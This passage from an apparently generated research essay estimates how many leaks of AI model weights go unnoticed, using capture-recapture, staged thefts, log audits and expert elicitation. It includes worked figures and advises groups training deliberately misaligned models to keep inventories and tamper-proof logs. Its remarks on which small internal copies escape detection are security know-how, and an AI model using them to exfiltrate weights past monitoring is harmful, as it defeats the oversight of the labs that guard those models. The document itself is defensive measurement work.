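| Public | 4 | 0.95 | 1.4 to 9.6 | What anyone could do with the model |
| Covert | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 30 | The holder's aims and resources |
| Covert, with discovery delays averaging four years | 0 | 0.037 | 0 to 81 | The same |
| Covert, with very poor detection | 0 | 0.01 | 0 to 300 | The same |

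The three covert rows are alternatives, so nobody should add or average them. If a single total is unavoidable, adding the upper limits for public leaks and for one of the covert rows gives a cautious ceiling, about 40 for a covert share of 0.1. Readers who disagree with the assumed share can divide by their own. Someone who thinks 5% of covert leaks would reach the record, for example, gets an upper limit of 3.0/0.05, or 60 covert leaks. The estimate should also include the exposure, so that others can calculate rates and compare laboratories of different sizes.

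## Can the share of missed leaks be measured?

All these corrections need a value for p, the recorded share, and so far the values for covert leaks have been guesses. Researchers who study other hidden events estimate this share in four ways. They compare overlapping lists, stage events to see how many people notice, search old records for cases that everyone missed, or question experts.

### Comparing overlapping lists

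Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of events.

Suppose one list has n₁ events, another has n₂, and m events are on both. If the lists are independent and every event is equally likely to be on a given list, the share of the second list that is also on the first (m/n₂) should be about the same as the share of all events on the first (n₁/N). That gives

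N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the lists have 20 and 15 events, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the lists contain 29 different events, so about 21 are probably on neither.

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction reduces the problem:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47

The two lists together would then hold 29 of 47 events, or 62%. The margin of error is wide, with the usual approximation putting the top of the 95% range at about 67 events. If someone fails to recognise one of the six shared events when matching the lists, the simple estimate rises from 50 to 60.

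The method has been useful where several organisations can observe the same event. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies it to a database of 1,562 deadly incidents at sea between 2014 and 2025. The study groups the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, charities and the media, and treats each group as a list. Its model allows for links between the lists and estimates that the database contains 53% to 72% of all deadly incidents. Incidents with fewer deaths were more likely to be missing.

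### What the pathogen lists allow

Manheim and Lewis drew on several partly overlapping lists of pathogen accidents, but the overlaps they describe are hard to use. The medical literature review contained three of their 71 events, and one of those three, a cowpox infection, was on no other list. That leaves an overlap of two. As noted earlier, 23 of the 71 events happened in the country and years that the review covered, so the other sources had 22 of them. The formula gives

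22 × 3 / 2 = 33

If the overlap had been one event instead of two, the estimate would have been 66. Some of the 22 events infected nobody, so a review of infections could not have included them.

The Sunshine Project's records and the official reports to Congress would make a better pair, because both cover American laboratories from 2003 to 2006. But Manheim and Lewis don't say how many events appear in both, and the official reports often omit where and when an accident happened, which makes matching difficult. The Belgian survey's anonymity encourages people to describe accidents, but it also makes it hard to check whether two people mean the same one.

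### Lists that share their sources

For AI leaks, the lists are unlikely to be independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both collect news reports, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases miss incidents without media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

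Suppose 100 leaks happen and newspapers cover 20 of them. One database includes 16 of those 20, another includes 15, and 12 are in both. The formula gives

16 × 15 / 12 = 20

This is exactly the number of leaks in the newspapers. The estimate omits the other 80 because they had no chance of being on either list. The four known public leaks could produce the same false reassurance. If two lists each contained exactly those four, the estimate would be 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which seems to show that no leaks were missed.

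Lists also overlap too much if their compilers pass cases to each other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare this to moving fish from the first net straight into the second catch. They examined lists of problem drug users in England who had been treated, arrested or on probation. The police and probation services refer people to treatment, so a single contact with the authorities can put someone on two lists.

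The three lists contained 192,551 people. Each person was on one of seven possible combinations of lists, and a model with seven adjustable numbers can perfectly match the number of people in each combination. Jones and colleagues fitted four such models, which gave estimates of the total ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. Nothing in the data favored any of the four. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected 927,000, which experts considered infeasible.

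The method can still be useful despite these problems. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* (2016), Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases of a disease and three surveillance systems that referred patients to each other and missed some groups more than others. Every method was biased in at least one scenario, but in the most complex one, methods that allowed for earlier detections came within 20% to 30% of the true total. However, the researchers knew how their simulated systems were connected, which nobody knows for thefts of weights.

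### Events that are harder to detect than others

Even independent lists lead to an underestimate of the total if some events are much harder to detect than others, because the easy ones appear on several lists and make the lists look more complete than they are. The statistician Anne Chao derived a minimum estimate of the number of missed events that allows for such differences. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews it.

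Suppose there are T independent lists, and each leak has its own chance π of being on any one of them. The chance that it is on none is (1 − π)^T. Let f₁ be the number of leaks on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two. If π were the same for every leak, the expected number on no list would be about

((T − 1) / T) × f₁² / (2f₂)

If π varies, the true number missed is higher on average, because leaks with a low π make up more of the missed ones. The formula therefore gives a minimum. With four lists, 12 leaks on exactly one and 4 on exactly two, it is

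(3/4) × 12² / (2 × 4) = 13.5

A thousand secret copies that no list could contain would not change f₁ or f₂, so the minimum would still be 13.5. That minimum would be correct, but it would be of little use for estimating theft by spies.

There is no equally general maximum. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that different reasonable assumptions about unequal detection can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with five rounds of trapping. Two common assumptions about how detection varies predict the same shares of captured animals caught once, twice and so on, to within about 0.1 percentage points, so only an enormous sample could show which is right. But if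 biologists caught 100 different animals, one assumption implies that they missed 83 and the other 156.

One response is to estimate only part of the total. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose counting only individuals whose chance of capture is above some threshold. An analyst could similarly estimate the number of leaks that had at least a 10% chance of being recorded, and state that the figure leaves out the best-hidden ones.

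Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, go further and argue that nobody should publish a total unless they can justify the assumption behind it. They re-examined four lists of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, which contained 4,400 people. Assuming that two of the lists were independent gave 9,691 deaths, while the original analysis's assumption gave 16,941. They could defend the first assumption because they knew how each organisation had chosen whom to interview. Nobody has comparable knowledge about covert leaks, so by their standard nobody should use capture-recapture to estimate the total.

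### Staging thefts to see how many staff notice

Software engineers sometimes plant known bugs in a program before testing it, a technique called fault seeding. If the testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, they have probably found about 75% of the real ones too. If they found 30 real bugs, the program probably had about 40.

A laboratory can do the same with leaks. An authorised tester copies a dummy file that is the same size as a real checkpoint and stored in the same place, and the laboratory records whether its staff notice. The tester uses a dummy because copying real weights could cause a leak. An alert that nobody understands, like OpenAI's early warnings, should count as a miss.

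Suppose staff catch 6 of 20 staged thefts. The estimated detection probability is 30%, with a 95% interval of 11.9% to 54.3%. Each real theft that staff notice would then represent about 3.3 real thefts, but this multiplier could be anywhere between 1.8 and 8.4. If staff caught 60 of 200 staged thefts, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%, and the multiplier would be between 2.7 and 4.2. Few small groups could stage 200 thefts, but twenty groups with similar security could stage ten each and pool the results.

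Staged thefts may be easier to catch than real ones, because testers tend to use methods they already know, while a spy may have better ones. Staff who have heard about the exercise may also watch the logs more closely than usual. But tests may also be harder to catch, because testers may know where the alarms are, and a test may last an afternoon, while a real intruder can stay for months and make more mistakes. A real thief might also boast or ask for a ransom. The 30% therefore measures how well staff catch these particular tests, and the interval doesn't cover the difference between tests and real thefts.

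The mix of tests matters for the same reason. Suppose ten of the 20 attempts were large network transfers, of which staff caught six, and ten were small files copied by an employee, of which they caught none. If 90% of real thefts were of the small, internal kind, the estimated detection probability would be

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.06

or 6%, not 30%. Even that is uncertain, because missing ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection probability of up to about 26% for that kind of theft. It would be better to report the two results separately.

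Staged thefts measure how often a company notices a theft, and can show whether staff pass an alert to their managers. They can't show whether the company would tell the public, because managers would learn that it was a test before deciding. The tests also cover only the computers they are run on. LLaMA and miqu probably leaked from other organisations' machines, where Meta and Mistral couldn't have run such a test without permission.

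But a tester can keep a copy as secret as a spy would. Of the four methods, only such a test directly measures how often staff notice a covert theft.

### Searching old records

Investigators can also look for events that people missed at the time. Manheim and Lewis describe a review of old medical records from the American biological weapons programme, which found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. The public had learned of three deaths much earlier, but the hundreds of nonfatal infections became known only through the review.

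A similar search helped in Italy, where health officials look for sudden paralysis in children as a possible sign of polio. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* reports that routine telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children, while hospital records showed 2.72. Combining the two sources by capture-recapture gave an estimate of 3.84, so even the hospital records probably missed some cases.

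To estimate the share of leaks that were missed, investigators should search a random sample. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police reports on road crashes, draws on a single source, so it can't compare separate lists. Instead, it relies partly on checking reports that had not been flagged as relevant. A laboratory could similarly check past accesses to its weights that raised no alarm.

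Suppose a laboratory noticed four thefts over several years, and its logs contain 2,000 other accesses. Investigators examine 200 of these at random and find one theft. That suggests about ten thefts among the 2,000, so the laboratory noticed roughly 4 of 14, or 29%. Because one theft is very little evidence, the 95% interval for missed thefts runs from one to about 55, and the share noticed could be from 7% to 80%. If the investigators had examined the 200 most suspicious accesses instead, they might have found more thefts, but they couldn't have multiplied the result by ten to estimate the total.

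The searches at OpenAI and Google described earlier began with an alert or a tip. Such searches are a good way to find incidents, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many remain undetected.

Investigators can find a theft only if the logs still cover it and they recognise the entry as suspicious, so their search needs to be tested too. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) relabels up to three quarters of known collisions with animals as ordinary crashes, then compares its estimate of how many were hidden with the true number. A laboratory could mix the logs of ten staged thefts into the sample. If the investigators recognised only five, an estimate of ten missed thefts should be raised to about 20.

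An auditor with access to a company's old internal incident reports could also estimate the reporting probability by counting how many of those incidents became public. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cybersecurity incidents are publicly reported, with large differences between industries and types of incident. That figure covers far more than stolen weights, so it would be a poor value for p.

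### Asking experts

If no data are available, analysts can ask experts. In a structured exercise, each expert answers separately, gives a range, and explains their reasons. The questions should be specific. For example, "If an employee copied a 16 GB file to a personal drive, what is the chance that anyone would notice within a year?" has a clearer answer than "What share of leaks do we miss?", which mixes several kinds of leak.

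Experts are often overconfident. When they give ranges that they are 90% sure of, the true value typically falls outside far more than 10% of the time. Organisers can check this with questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such questions and only five of the ranges contain the answer, organisers can give that expert less weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 times.

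Staged thefts can provide test questions with known answers, which are hard to find for covert theft. Before the 20 attempts, the organisers could ask security staff to predict how many they would catch. If someone predicted between 15 and 19 and the result was 6, their judgment should probably count for less in the estimate for real spies. But an expert who predicts the tests well may still be wrong about a foreign intelligence agency, whose successful thefts nobody can count.

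*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends giving no estimate if the experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A range of 0.1% to 50% for p for covert leaks would exceed that limit. The organisers could still publish the range so readers can see how much the experts disagree.

### Which method suits which leaks?

| Method | What it measures | Does it reach covert leaks? | Cost |
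|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Noticing and reporting together | Only those that could have been on a list | Low, if lists exist |
| Staged thefts | Noticing, and reporting within the organisation | Yes, for the kinds of theft staged | Moderate, higher for realistic attacks |
| Searches of old records | Noticing; also reporting, if auditors see internal files | Only those that left recognisable traces | Moderate to high |
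| Expert judgement | Either or both, depending on the question | Yes, but only as opinion | Low to moderate |

For covert leaks, the best estimate would combine methods. If staged thefts suggest that staff notice 30% of leaks and an audit suggests that companies disclose 10% of those they notice, p is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. Expert judgement is most useful for the remaining unknowns, such as how much harder a spy is to catch than a tester. Capture-recapture is better suited to pathogen accidents, which several organisations may record separately.

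### What a research group should record

A group that trains deliberately misaligned models could begin with an inventory of its checkpoints. For each one, it would record the file's hash, any planted mark, the behaviour the model was trained to show, and the location, creation date and deletion date of every authorised copy. The group could use the dates to calculate exposure in model-years. Investigators could use the list of copies to decide which machines to search. Such a list would have helped OpenAI find the checkpoint it overlooked for six days.

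The group also needs access logs that show who opened each file, when, for what purpose and how much data they copied. It should keep these logs for years instead of 90 days. A small group's logs take up little space, and only old entries can show what happened to a model before anyone became suspicious. The group should store the logs where someone who breaks into the research server can't edit them.

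For every staged theft, the group should write down the method, the size of the file, whether staff knew about the exercise, and how long they took to notice, if they did. It should also document each search, including how many records the investigators checked and how many staged thefts they recognised.

Tests that staff failed and searches that found nothing should be reported too. Suppose many groups each stage ten thefts and the true detection probability is 30%. If only groups that catch at least five publish their results, the published average will be about 54%, and anyone who relies on it will multiply the number of detected leaks by 1.9 instead of 3.3. Groups may be reluctant to publish failures, because a list of undetected methods would help thieves. They could send the details to a trusted organisation that publishes only the combined totals.
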